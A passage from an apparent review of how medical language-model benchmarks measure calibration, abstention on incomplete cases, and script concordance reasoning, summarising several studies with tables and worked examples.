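which is positive whenever p is above 25%. Even the answers the models were least sure of beat that threshold, so a policy of leaving blanks when the expected score was negative left none at all, for any model in any year. In general, with a points for a right answer and a deduction of b for a wrong one, answering pays when p is above b / (a + b). Had the exam deducted as much for an error as it gave for a right answer, the threshold would have been 50%, and every model in the table would have gained by skipping its least confident tenth. A deduction nine times the reward would raise the threshold to 90%, which may be closer to the stakes of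 a dangerous misdiagnosis.

A model can have a lower calibration error without its confidence being a better guide to which of its answers are right. In the study, MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, had a calibration error 0.026 lower than Gemma's, mostly because its confidence was lower on everything. Its confidence scores were no better than Gemma's at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

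### Why exam calibration may not carry over to patients

A model that is well calibrated on one set of cases can be poorly calibrated on another. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of people with disease A and 10% of people with disease B. If an exam features the two diseases equally often, 90% of cases with the symptom are A, and a model that states 90% confidence in A is well calibrated. In a clinic where B is nine times as common as A, 1,000 patients with one disease or the other would include 100 with A and 900 with B, and 90 in each group would have the symptom. A case that was easy in the exam is now ambiguous, because the chance of A is only 50%, and a model that still states 90% confidence is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

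In multiple-choice questions, the right answer is also always among the options. A model can reach 90% confidence by eliminating three of the four options, even if it would never have thought of the remaining one. Real patients don't come with a list of possible diagnoses, so some probability should be left for diseases nobody has considered yet.

Exam questions also provide little evidence about the middle of the confidence scale, where answers about ambiguous patients belong. In the Spanish study, most answers had very high confidence. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues grouped answers by confidence, and in all but one of the groups below 90% with enough answers to count, the models were right less than half the time. Expected calibration error gives these groups little weight because they contain few answers, so a model could have a small error on an exam even if its "70%" was almost meaningless.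 Most answers about ambiguous patients would fall in this range.

The Spanish study's measure of confidence raises another difficulty, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, not to diseases. Suppose a model's reply would begin with "heart attack" 40% of the time, "myocardial infarction" 30% and "MI" 10%. All three name the same disease, so the highest single probability is half the total the model gives to that diagnosis. Adding up the synonyms would fix that example, but the total would still be the probability that the reply names the disease, which depends on the texts the model learned from and on its later training. It need not match the share of similar patients who turn out to have the disease.

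Using option numbers avoids the problem of synonyms, but results still depend on the format. When Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked Gemma to give a reason for each option before its final answer, its accuracy on the same 108 questions fell from 77% to 62%. Gemma's average confidence of 99% in the simpler format evidently reflected how strongly it favoured one number at that moment, and was a poor guide to whether its answer would stay the same when it had to give reasons.

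The problem remains when researchers ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Boie and colleagues warn that models may use the 0-to-100 scale differently, so part of the difference between two models could come from how they express doubt. This matters less to a user, who sees only the stated number and must decide whether to trust it. But researchers can check those numbers for ambiguous patients only if the benchmark includes them.

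### How many benchmarks test doubt

Few medical benchmarks test whether a model can express uncertainty. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assessed 56 benchmarks for medical language models against MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria, and found that 51 of them (91%) did not evaluate how models handle uncertainty. Nineteen measured only a single quality, such as accuracy. Forty-nine did nothing about the risk that models had seen the questions in training, which is a particular concern for exam papers that have circulated for years.

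The scores involve some judgement. A language model proposed them from each benchmark's published materials, and three researchers with clinical informatics experience reviewed them and settled disagreements by discussion. Even if the reviewers had wrongly failed ten benchmarks, the share lacking a test for uncertainty would still be 73%. The reported share is slightly dated, because the search for benchmarks ended in July 2025.

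The criterion concerns what a benchmark measures, and a benchmark can meet it without including any difficult patients. Boie and colleagues asked for a confidence score after every MedMCQA question, which tests whether a model can express uncertainty. But examiners wrote those questions to have one right answer, so a well-informed doctor would have little reason for doubt, and the scores mostly measure the model's uncertainty about its own knowledge.

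## Altered questions and incomplete records: when withholding an answer is correct

Benchmark designers can also create ambiguity on purpose by removing a fact that a question's known answer depends on, so that a careful doctor would decline to answer or ask for more information. Because the designers know what is missing, they can mark "cannot be determined" as correct without a vote of specialists. The answer key stays reliable as long as the missing fact is essential.

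### Removing a fact from an exam question

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied this idea to 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. To build their benchmark, MedAbstain, they had a language model list the key facts in each question, choose the one most needed to answer correctly, and rewrite the question without it. The researchers then copied both the original and altered versions and added an option to abstain to each copy.

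The table gives results for six models on MedQA, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The accuracy figures come from the versions without an abstain option.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Abstained, original | Abstained, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 56% | 3% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 54% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 48% | 13% | 21% |
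| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 43% | 38% | 49% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26% | 23% | 41% | 39% |

A model that can detect missing information should abstain more often on the altered questions than on the originals. Qwen3-0.6B abstained about equally often on both, so its abstentions had little to do with the missing information. GPT-4.1 never abstained, and neither did the other three OpenAI models under any prompt. Those zeros may partly reflect how the study recorded answers, because Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o rejected all the options in 30% of difficult cases where none was right.

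Larger models were not consistently more cautious. Within the Qwen3 family, the smallest model abstained on 39% of the altered MedQA questions, the 8-billion-parameter model on 13% and the 14-billion-parameter model on 28%.

Human annotators checked a sample of 49 altered questions and judged that an expert would abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen model under review abstained on only five of those 38, missing 87% of the cases that called for abstention. It also abstained on two of the other 11. Those 11 questions are a warning to designers that deleting the most informative fact does not always make a question unanswerable.

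A more serious problem with MedAbstain's accuracy figures is that the altered questions keep their original answers, so abstaining counts as an error even when it is the right response. On the 49 checked questions, a model could score at most 22% if it abstained exactly when the annotators thought an expert would. Errors in MedQA's original answer key also carry over to the altered versions.

### Measuring doubt with conformal prediction

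A model may be unsure of the answer it picks. Machcha and colleagues measured this doubt by the number of options on a model's list, or set. They used conformal prediction, the method Google's dermatology researchers used to decide how many diagnoses to list.

The researchers used 30% of the questions to set each model's threshold, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. If the threshold is 15%, for example, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%.

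| Question | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D | Set | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% | A | 1 |
| 2 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | A, B | 2 |
| 3 | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% | A, B, C, D | 4 |

A model that often assigns a low probability to the right answer needs a low threshold, which produces large sets. But on the altered questions, the original answer is still scored as correct, so meeting the 90% target does not show whether the model should have abstained.

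Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an abstain option raises uncertainty and abstention far more than removing a fact does, while larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning bring little improvement. Part of this result follows from the test design, since a model can't choose an option that isn't there. Adding an option also allows larger answer sets. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step on MedQA, its sets contained all five options before the researchers added the abstain option and all six afterward, so the increase is not evidence of greater doubt.

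The result also depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average set on MedQA grew from 3.3 options to 4.6 with the abstain option and to 3.7 with a missing fact. For GPT-4.1, it grew from 1.9 to 2.0 with the abstain option and to 2.7 with a missing fact. For each of the four most accurate models in that part of the study, the set grew more with the missing fact. This is encouraging because it means their probabilities partly reflected the gap even when the models answered anyway.

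### Removing the right answer

In *CLEAR*, Guo and colleagues kept each patient's story the same and changed the answer options. They drew 1,200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA and the JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of difficult published cases that ask "What would you do next?" The two OpenAI models answered only 400 from each set. The researchers paired the right answer with one wrong option, then added more wrong options one at a time. In other versions, they replaced the right answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

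| Change to the options | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second wrong option added | MedQA | Accuracy fell by 14 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7 points for Qwen2.5-72B |
| Third wrong option added | MedQA | Accuracy fell by a further 7 and 4 points |
| Right answer replaced by "None of the Above" | JAMA | GPT-5.2 chose it about 50% of the time |
| Right answer replaced by "I don't know" | JAMA | GPT-5.2 chose it 25% of the time |
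| Right answer replaced by "I need assistance" | JAMA | GPT-5.2 chose it 20% of the time |
| "I don't know" offered as well as "None of the Above" | JAMA | The 17 models chose "I don't know" 5% of the time on average and a wrong option 71% of the time |

On the JAMA cases, each extra wrong option reduced abstention about twice as much as it reduced accuracy, and three to four times as much for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning raised average abstention by 8.5 points on MedMCQA but only 2.4 on the JAMA cases.

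Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit", and report that it widens as models grow. This measure can be misleading. If accuracy rises from 60% in a smaller model to 90% in a larger one, and abstention from 30% to 50%, the deficit grows from 30 points to 40 even though the larger model is better at both tasks.

The abstain options also call for different judgements. "None of the Above" is correct only if every listed option is wrong, so choosing it takes confidence as well as caution. "I don't know" doesn't require that confidence, yet GPT-5.2 chose it half as often. If the model's caution depended only on the evidence, the wording should not have affected its choices so much.

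Some of the wrong answers may be less alarming than they seem. If a case asks what to do next and the best action is missing from the options, a doctor might reasonably choose the second best. The study did not measure how close the wrong options were to the right one, so its error rates do not separate dangerous choices from sensible ones.

### When a missing fact does not matter

Doctors rarely have complete information, but they can often decide without it. A benchmark that treats every gap as a reason to abstain therefore rewards needless abstention, which can mean extra tests or delayed treatment. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with clinical scoring systems, which add up points for a patient's findings and recommend a decision when the total reaches a threshold.

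Let S_min be the patient's score if every missing item adds the fewest possible points, S_max the score if every missing item adds the most, and T the threshold. The decision is undeterminable only if

S_min < T ≤ S_max.

CURB-65, a pneumonia severity score, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Suppose a hospital considers admitting patients who score at least 2.

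| Patient | Known points | Missing items | Possible score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 72, confused | 2 | Urea, breathing rate, blood pressure | 2 to 5 | Met |
| Aged 72, not confused, normal breathing and blood pressure | 1 | Urea | 1 to 2 | Cannot be determined |
| Aged 50, not confused, normal breathing and blood pressure | 0 | Urea | 0 to 1 | Not met |

The confused patient has the least complete record, but two known points are enough to make the decision. The other two patients lack a urea result, and that result could change the decision for the 72-year-old but not for the 50-year-old.

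ClinDet-Bench has 94 cases from 16 scoring systems. Watanabe and colleagues first asked each model to explain the scoring systems, then tested it only on the ones it explained correctly, so wrong decisions are unlikely to come from not knowing the rules. The eight models were almost always right when they had complete information.

The next table shows their accuracy on incomplete cases under two prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a decision. The cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure, and warned that mistakes would get the user fined and imprisoned.

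| Model | Determinable, plain | Undeterminable, plain | Determinable, cautious | Undeterminable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 11% | 85% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 34% | 97% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 57% | 93% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 64% | 62% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 62% | 72% | 69% |

Each percentage comes from only 21 to 32 cases, so differences of a few points mean little. Answering too soon was clearly the more common error. With step-by-step reasoning but no warning, the eight models got 102 of 226 undeterminable cases wrong (45%), compared with 21 of 214 determinable ones (10%).

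GPT-5.2 abstained needlessly in a case involving the Apgar score, which rates newborn babies on five items worth up to two points each. A total of 7 or more is normal. The baby had 7 points from four items, with no information about muscle tone. The total had to be between 7 and 9 and was therefore normal, but the model answered "Unable to determine" because one item was missing.

Watanabe and colleagues found that models that did better on undeterminable cases tended to do worse on determinable ones (a correlation of −0.45). They conclude that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless abstention, but their own results do not support "inevitably". Under the cautious prompt, Gemini 3 Pro improved by 24 points on undeterminable cases and still got every determinable one right. GPT-5.2 improved by 46 points without losing accuracy on determinable cases, and step-by-step reasoning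 alone was enough to produce that gain. Llama 4 Maverick gained 22 points on undeterminable cases but lost 19 on determinable ones.

Asking models to check their own work helped little. Under the plain prompt, o3-pro approved all 32 of its answers to undeterminable cases, although only 11 were right.

The most common mistake was to assume a value for a missing item. In one pancreatitis case, Gemini 3 Pro was given normal results for four of the eight items in a severity score. It correctly calculated that at least three of the four missing results would have to be abnormal for the disease to count as severe, but it treated this as unlikely and answered "Not met".

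That may have been a reasonable guess, but the available results did not rule out severe disease, and the missing blood tests could have settled the question. A three-way answer cannot distinguish a model that assigns a 5% chance to severe disease from one that assigns 50%. A benchmark that also asked for a probability could give Gemini credit for a good estimate and still mark its firm conclusion as wrong.

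### Hospital notes that do not meet the criteria

Real records are longer and messier than short written cases. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice that a hospital note does not meet the official criteria for a diagnosis. They collected criteria from professional guidelines and marked the evidence for each criterion in more than 24,000 notes from a Boston hospital. To create uncertain cases, they masked some of the evidence in half the notes. Experts then checked that the masking had not changed the diagnosis.

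Under this design, a model has to name the most likely disease and recognise when the evidence is incomplete, rather than choose between diagnosing and abstaining. For example, one note pointed mainly to acute liver failure but did not establish that the patient had no history of cirrhosis, which is a criterion for that diagnosis. The patient could therefore have had a sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis, which would need different treatment.

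The best off-the-shelf model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.057 for recognising uncertainty, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Half the notes were incomplete, so random guessing would get a simple yes-or-no question right about half the time. The measure must therefore require more than a correct yes or no. After training on notes with marked evidence, the same kinds of model, which the researchers named ConfiDx, scored between 0.594 and 0.658.

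In a smaller comparison that is easier to interpret, the researchers gave models 20 published case reports, each with the correct diagnosis and its criteria, and asked whether the report contained enough evidence for that diagnosis. Five large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 52%, while the ConfiDx models scored 80% to 90%. Each report accounts for five percentage points of a model's score, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is wide.

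ConfiDx also helped doctors recognise uncertainty. On 200 cases, one group of specialists improved by 10.7% when they could see the model's output, although their diagnoses were not much more accurate. The doctors did better than the model alone, so it was more useful as a second reader than as a replacement.

### Insurance claims with missing information

Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, built a similar test from South Korea's rules on paying for cancer drugs. For each of 74 treatments, they wrote one eligible, one ineligible and one undeterminable case. For example, a patient with recurrent cervical cancer qualifies for topotecan as a second-line treatment but not as a first-line one, so the case is undeterminable if the record omits the line of treatment.

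A patient who fails one condition is ineligible, whatever information is missing. As in ClinDet-Bench, missing information therefore justifies withholding an answer only if it could change the decision.

Six models received the official guidelines and a definition of each answer. They correctly classified 93% to 99% of the eligible cases and 86% to 97% of the ineligible ones. The best model on undeterminable cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified 70% correctly, and the worst, GPT-5.4, 45%. When the models got these cases wrong, they nearly always called them eligible. That mistake can be expensive for a hospital, because the insurer may refuse to pay after the patient has had the drug.

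Of the models' 235 errors, 196 came from assuming a missing fact and only 19 from abstaining when they could have answered. The models answered too soon on 44% of the undeterminable cases and abstained needlessly on 2% of the others.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from poor reading. Most models missed a footnote that restricts certain immunotherapy drugs to designated hospitals. A model that misses this rule has no basis for flagging that the record omits the hospital. ClinDet-Bench reduces this problem by first confirming the model's knowledge of the rules.

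Seo and colleagues also point out that missing information means different things in different settings. If a patient's record mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may reasonably assume there was none, but an insurance reviewer needs proof. The same problem affects ClinDet-Bench, where models often treated unmentioned findings as absent. Doctors do not write down every symptom a patient lacks. A benchmark designer therefore has to tell the model whether missing information means "no" or "unknown", or some of the errors will be disagreements about how to read a record.

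### Learning the format instead of the medicine

Models may learn to recognise an altered question without understanding what is missing. In *CLEAR*, "None of the Above" is the right answer whenever it appears. A model that always chose it would score 100% on those questions with no medical knowledge. The models in the study plainly did not do this, but a developer who trained a model on similar questions could accidentally teach it to.

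Designers can guard against it by offering the same options for every case. MedAbstain adds its abstain option to both altered and unaltered questions. In ClinDet-Bench and the insurance test, about a third of the cases are undeterminable, so a model that always abstained would be right only on those.

Worked examples can reintroduce a cue to abstain. When Machcha and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B four solved questions before each test question, its abstention rate rose from 13% to 29% on altered MedQA questions and fell from 8% to 6% on intact ones. Only the pool of examples for the altered questions included some in which abstaining was correct, so the model may have copied the examples rather than become better at spotting missing facts.

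A related doubt applies to ConfiDx because the researchers masked its training and test notes in the same way. The models could have learned what a masked note looks like. Their average score for recognising uncertainty fell to 0.471 on diseases absent from the training data and to 0.497 on notes from another health system, still far above the untrained models' scores. But the researchers had masked those notes too, so notes that doctors left incomplete in ordinary practice would be a better test.

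An abstain option can even make guessing easier. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without an image. Replacing one of the four wrong options with "Unknown" raised accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points. The researchers infer that models easily ruled out "Unknown". Ruling out one of five options raises the success rate of a blind guess from 20% to 25%, about the size of the smaller gains.

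When the images were removed from the same questions, GPT-5 still got 38% right, while GPT-4o scored 3% because it often refused to answer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that refusing may have been the better response. If the answer key had counted refusals as correct, GPT-4o would probably have beaten GPT-5 by a wide margin.

### Uncertainty when no option is correct

A hospital might not need a model to abstain if it could measure the model's uncertainty and refer doubtful cases to a doctor. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of measuring uncertainty on 12 models that answer questions about medical images. Some methods use the probabilities of the words in the answer, and others check whether the model's answers agree when the same question is repeated several times.

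The models' accuracy on the 1,680 questions ranged from 34% to 47%, even with the right answer among the options. The best AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-4.1-Mini, all eight methods gave calibration errors above 0.39.

The researchers then replaced the right answer with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, but measured uncertainty barely changed. A hospital that referred every case above a fixed uncertainty level would therefore have referred about as many cases as before, but far more of the answers to the remaining cases would have been wrong.

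This seems to conflict with the MedAbstain results, in which the most accurate models became less certain when a fact was missing. One possible explanation is that deleting a fact weakens the case for every answer, whereas deleting the right option still leaves plausible wrong ones. The two studies also used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even so, a method that detects one kind of gap may miss another.

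Fazla and colleagues did find one use for the uncertainty measures. A model that was less certain about the original question was more likely to change its answer when the options changed. Developers could use the measures to find fragile answers before a system reaches patients. The measures offer less protection in a clinic, where nobody can be sure that the right diagnosis is on the list.

### The kinds of doubt that deletion can create

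Deleting a fact creates reducible uncertainty, because restoring the fact settles the question. This kind of doubt is important to test because physicians in the HealthBench study disagreed most when a conversation lacked information or was unclearly worded. But an abstention alone does not show that a model can identify what is missing. For the 72-year-old with one known CURB-65 point, "I need the urea result" is much more useful than "I don't know". A benchmark could give credit for naming the missing test, and ConfiDx partly does this by scoring how well models explain their uncertainty. Even its trained models scored only 0.21 to 0.25 on that measure.

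Constructed tests also contain a far higher share of incomplete cases than a typical clinic. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of 32 US primary care clinics in which 13.6% of consultations lacked some clinical information. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of undeterminable cases and 5% of the others. In a benchmark with 100 of each, only five of its 65 abstentions are needless. In a clinic where 140 of 1,000 patients are undeterminable, it abstains correctly for 84 patients and needlessly for 43, so about a third of its abstentions are needless. Designers should report separately how often a model answers undeterminable cases and how often it abstains needlessly, so that a hospital can work out the effect on its own patients.

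Irreducible uncertainty is much harder to construct than missing information. A woman with low-grade carcinoma in situ may have a complete record, yet it may still be unclear whether she needs surgery. A model that learned to check every record for missing items could do well on all of these benchmarks and still be overconfident about her treatment because it found nothing missing. Designers have to determine the right level of doubt for such a case from patients' outcomes or from how specialists' opinions split, because they can't set it by deleting a fact.

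## Script concordance tests: scoring a model against a split panel

For decades, medical schools have used the script concordance test to mark students against divided panels of specialists. The examinee reads a short case and a hypothesis about it, learns one new fact, and judges how much that fact changes the hypothesis. The "script" is the organised knowledge of a disease that experienced doctors use when they see a patient. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the format as a way to examine reasoning in ambiguous situations, which other tests measure poorly.

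*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman in an emergency department with weakness on her left side.

| If you were thinking of | And then you find |
|---|---|
| Brain abscess | She had dental work a month ago |
| Stroke | She uses a vaginal oestrogen cream every day |
| Brain metastasis | A CT scan of her head, without contrast dye, is normal |

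For each row, the examinee picks a number from −2 (the hypothesis is ruled out or nearly so) to +2 (it is certain or nearly so). A 0 means the new fact makes no difference.

### From votes to credit

A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same questions, and the answer key keeps all of their votes. An examinee's credit for a question is

credit = votes for the chosen answer / votes for the most popular answer.

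Suppose ten specialists split 5, 3 and 2 on one question.

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists who chose it | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

The final score is the average credit over all questions, usually given as a percentage. A specialist picked at random from this panel would earn 0.76 on average (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), so an expert can score in the seventies. In Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, specialists averaged 77%, trainee specialists 71% and medical students 52%.

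The rule gives random guesses more credit as the panel becomes more divided. A random guess earns 0.2 on average when the panel is unanimous and 0.4 on the question above. If two specialists chose each of the five answers, every answer would earn full credit and the question could not distinguish an expert from a guesser.

The test measures whether a new fact moves the examinee's opinion about as far as it moves the specialists' opinions. That is a useful part of handling doubt, but the test does not measure calibration, because the examinee gives only one answer even though the key contains the whole panel distribution. One model might give +1 a 50% chance of being the best answer, 0 a 30% chance and +2 a 20% chance, matching the panel's split. Another might be certain of +1. Both answer +1 and earn full credit. The size of the answer doesn't indicate confidence either, since a model can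 be completely sure that a fact is irrelevant, and a model that answers +2 may have little confidence in that answer.

### Language models take the test

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) presents a public benchmark of 750 script concordance questions from ten international datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. The questions cover diagnoses, investigations and treatments in fields from surgery to psychiatry. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

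The preprint tested four models, and the final paper, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, tested ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the final paper's results.

| Model | Preprint | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% | |
| o1-preview | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | | 55.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% | |
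| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the ten tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. They also did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice exams. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since even a specialist on the panel would not score close to 100%. The comparison with doctors is therefore more informative than the comparison with multiple-choice exams.

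According to the final paper, the models chose −2 and +2 too often and failed to recognise when new information should leave a hypothesis unchanged. McCoy's explanation, reported in ICT&health's *Study* (2025), is that experienced doctors quickly dismissed irrelevant facts, while the models tried to explain why those facts mattered and became confident in the wrong conclusion. For the woman with left-sided weakness, a model might treat the oestrogen cream as key evidence for stroke.

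Models trained to reason step by step before answering overused extreme answers the most. PcMED Project suggests that this training might make a model less flexible under uncertainty. The scores give that idea mixed support. GPT-4o, which lacks this training, outscored o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which have it, but o3 is also a reasoning model and scored highest.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on a much larger suite that includes the same questions. The suite's main ranking combines results from 19 automatically marked benchmarks and gives larger ones more weight. The script concordance test has 750 questions and contributes only about 5% of the total. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranks first, but a model could do so without being good at weighing new evidence.

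### A version built from emergency records

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the format to newer models and to cases based on real patients. An emergency physician wrote 194 cases from hospital notes, each with three to five possible diagnoses. The model then received evidence in stages, such as a laboratory result followed by a scan, and scored each new finding from −2 to +2. The cases contain 787 of these judgments.

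Two other emergency physicians scored every step independently and gave the same number only 52.6% of the time. A third settled the disagreements. Unlike McCoy and colleagues, the researchers kept only one correct answer per step. If one physician answered 0, another answered +1 and the third sided with +1, a model that answered 0 would lose marks for agreeing with the first physician.

The model does get partial credit for a near miss, because the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, a version of the kappa used in the psychiatric field trials. An answer one step away from the key receives a quarter of the maximum penalty, and an answer two steps away receives half. In the ten-specialist example, 0 and +2 would therefore receive the same penalty, even though more of the panel chose 0 than +2. These kappas cannot be compared with the percentages from McCoy and colleagues.

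The table compares two models with and without extended reasoning. The last column is the share of a model's non-zero scores that moved a diagnosis in the same direction as the model's own ranked list.

| Model | Agreement with key (kappa) | Non-zero scores | Consistent with own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 354 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 323 | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 418 | 97.1% |
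| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 737 | 87.4% |

Extended reasoning did not improve either model's agreement with the physicians. Claude treated far more findings as relevant with extended reasoning and contradicted itself more often, which resembles the behaviour McCoy described, whereas GPT-5.2 reacted to slightly fewer findings. Step-by-step reasoning therefore does not always cause overreaction, which seems to depend on how a particular model was trained.

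Mehandru and colleagues also gave the models a physician's written reasons for each step, which raised GPT-5.2's kappa from 0.677 to 0.795. They suggest that the models may have the medical knowledge but struggle to organise and update their beliefs. The experiment is weak evidence for this because some of the reasons nearly reveal the answer. For example, one explains why a finding makes pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) "the least likely diagnosis".

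### The advantage of staying near the middle

Medical educators have argued for years about whether script concordance scores are valid. In 2013 Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed an existing test and found that an examinee with no medical knowledge who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took it.

Lubarsky and colleagues replied that the panel in that test had only eight members, while earlier research had found that high-stakes tests need at least 15 for stable results. They repeated the calculation on three tests with larger panels and added a simulated examinee who guessed at random.

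| Test | Panel members | Random answers | Always 0 | Average trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 42 | 35.8% | 52.2% | 59.3% |
| Neurology | 16 | 35.9% | 53.2% | 67.9% |
| General surgery | 21 | 42.6% | 51.7% | 68.1% |

With larger panels, answering 0 every time no longer beats the average trainee. It still beats guessing by 9 to 17 points, and in radiation oncology it matches the average medical student. The researchers found no sign that real examinees did this, but considered the possibility a significant threat to the test's validity.

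The scores for random answers also show how divided these panels were. If a share m of the panel chose the most popular answer, a random guess earns 1/(5m) on average. By that formula, the most popular answer typically had about 56% of the votes in the first two tests and 47% in general surgery, so split panels were normal in all three.

A less obvious way to gain marks is to avoid −2 and +2. The panel's most common answer was one of these extremes on about 15% of the questions in two of the tests and 29% in the third. An examinee who writes +1 whenever they favour +2 will lose a little on those questions and gain on many of the others. In the ten-specialist example, switching from +2 to +1 raises the credit from 0.4 to 1. Lubarsky and colleagues cite a study by See, Tan and Lim in which this advantage disappeared once the panel's most common answer was an extreme on half the questions.

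A model that often answers −2 or +2 will lose marks on a typical script concordance test, and a developer could raise its score without improving its judgment by training it to prefer the middle of the scale. Always answering 0 scored about 52% on all three older tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview also scored about 52% on the 750 questions, but those are different tests, so the match may be a coincidence. Anyone who publishes a model's score on the benchmark should also publish the score for always answering 0 on the same questions.

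The objection does not explain everything McCoy and colleagues found. A model might choose +2 where a doctor would choose +1 because it reads the labels differently. But 0, which means the fact changes nothing, is harder to misread, and the models failed to choose it when they should have.

### What the proposed repairs would remove

To counter the strategy of always answering 0, Lubarsky and colleagues tried removing questions whose most popular answer was 0 from the radiation oncology data. They had to remove 16 of the 22 such questions before the strategy's score fell to two standard deviations below the average, a common pass mark. The shortened test was almost as reliable as the original by the usual statistical measure.

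But the deleted questions test whether an examinee can recognise an irrelevant fact. The researchers acknowledge this drawback for students, and it would be greater for language models, because McCoy and colleagues found them weakest at this skill. As with the indeterminate lung nodules, deletion would make the test tidier but unable to detect an important failure. Adding more questions with extreme answers, as See and colleagues did, also has a drawback, because a finding that nearly proves or rules out a diagnosis leaves little uncertainty to test.

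Another option is to merge −2 with −1 and +1 with +2, so that the examinee only says whether the hypothesis becomes less likely, stays the same or becomes more likely. Avoiding the extremes would then not help. Guessing would score higher, however, since random answers scored 44% to 54% on the three tests when Lubarsky and colleagues scored them this way. Scoring a language model on both scales would still help identify its errors. If its position relative to doctors improved greatly on the three-point scale, its main fault would be how strongly it reacts to new information. Without that improvement, the model would often be wrong about the direction as well.

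Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, note that the scoring methods reflect different views of what the test measures. The choice of method matters more for a benchmark that tests for appropriate doubt than for a school exam that only has to rank students.

### What a minority vote means

Partial credit rests on the assumption that the specialists in the minority had a defensible reason for their answer. Critics of the format doubt this, because some of a panel's disagreement may be error. If two of ten specialists choose +2, they may have noticed something the others missed, or they may have misread the question. If they misread it, anyone who made the same mistake would still score 0.4.

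Small panels make this worse. If eight specialists split 3, 2, 2 and 1 across −1, 0, +1 and +2, the most common answer is −1. If one of them switches from −1 to 0, the most common answer becomes 0 and the credit for −1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Two of the three tests in the table had panels of about 20 or fewer, although all three met the recommended minimum of 15.

Panels can also split when their members agree about the patient. Suppose two doctors both put the chance of a brain metastasis at 20% before the scan. Both believe that the scan would look normal in 30% of patients with metastases and 90% of those without. After a normal scan, both should put the chance at

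(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

Two doctors might agree on the probability of a diagnosis before and after a finding but still give different answers. If the probability falls to 8%, one might call the diagnosis "less likely" and answer −1, while the other calls it "almost ruled out" and answers −2. The answer key would record this as a disagreement. Asking doctors and models for a probability before and after each finding would avoid this problem and supply the stated confidence that the present format lacks.

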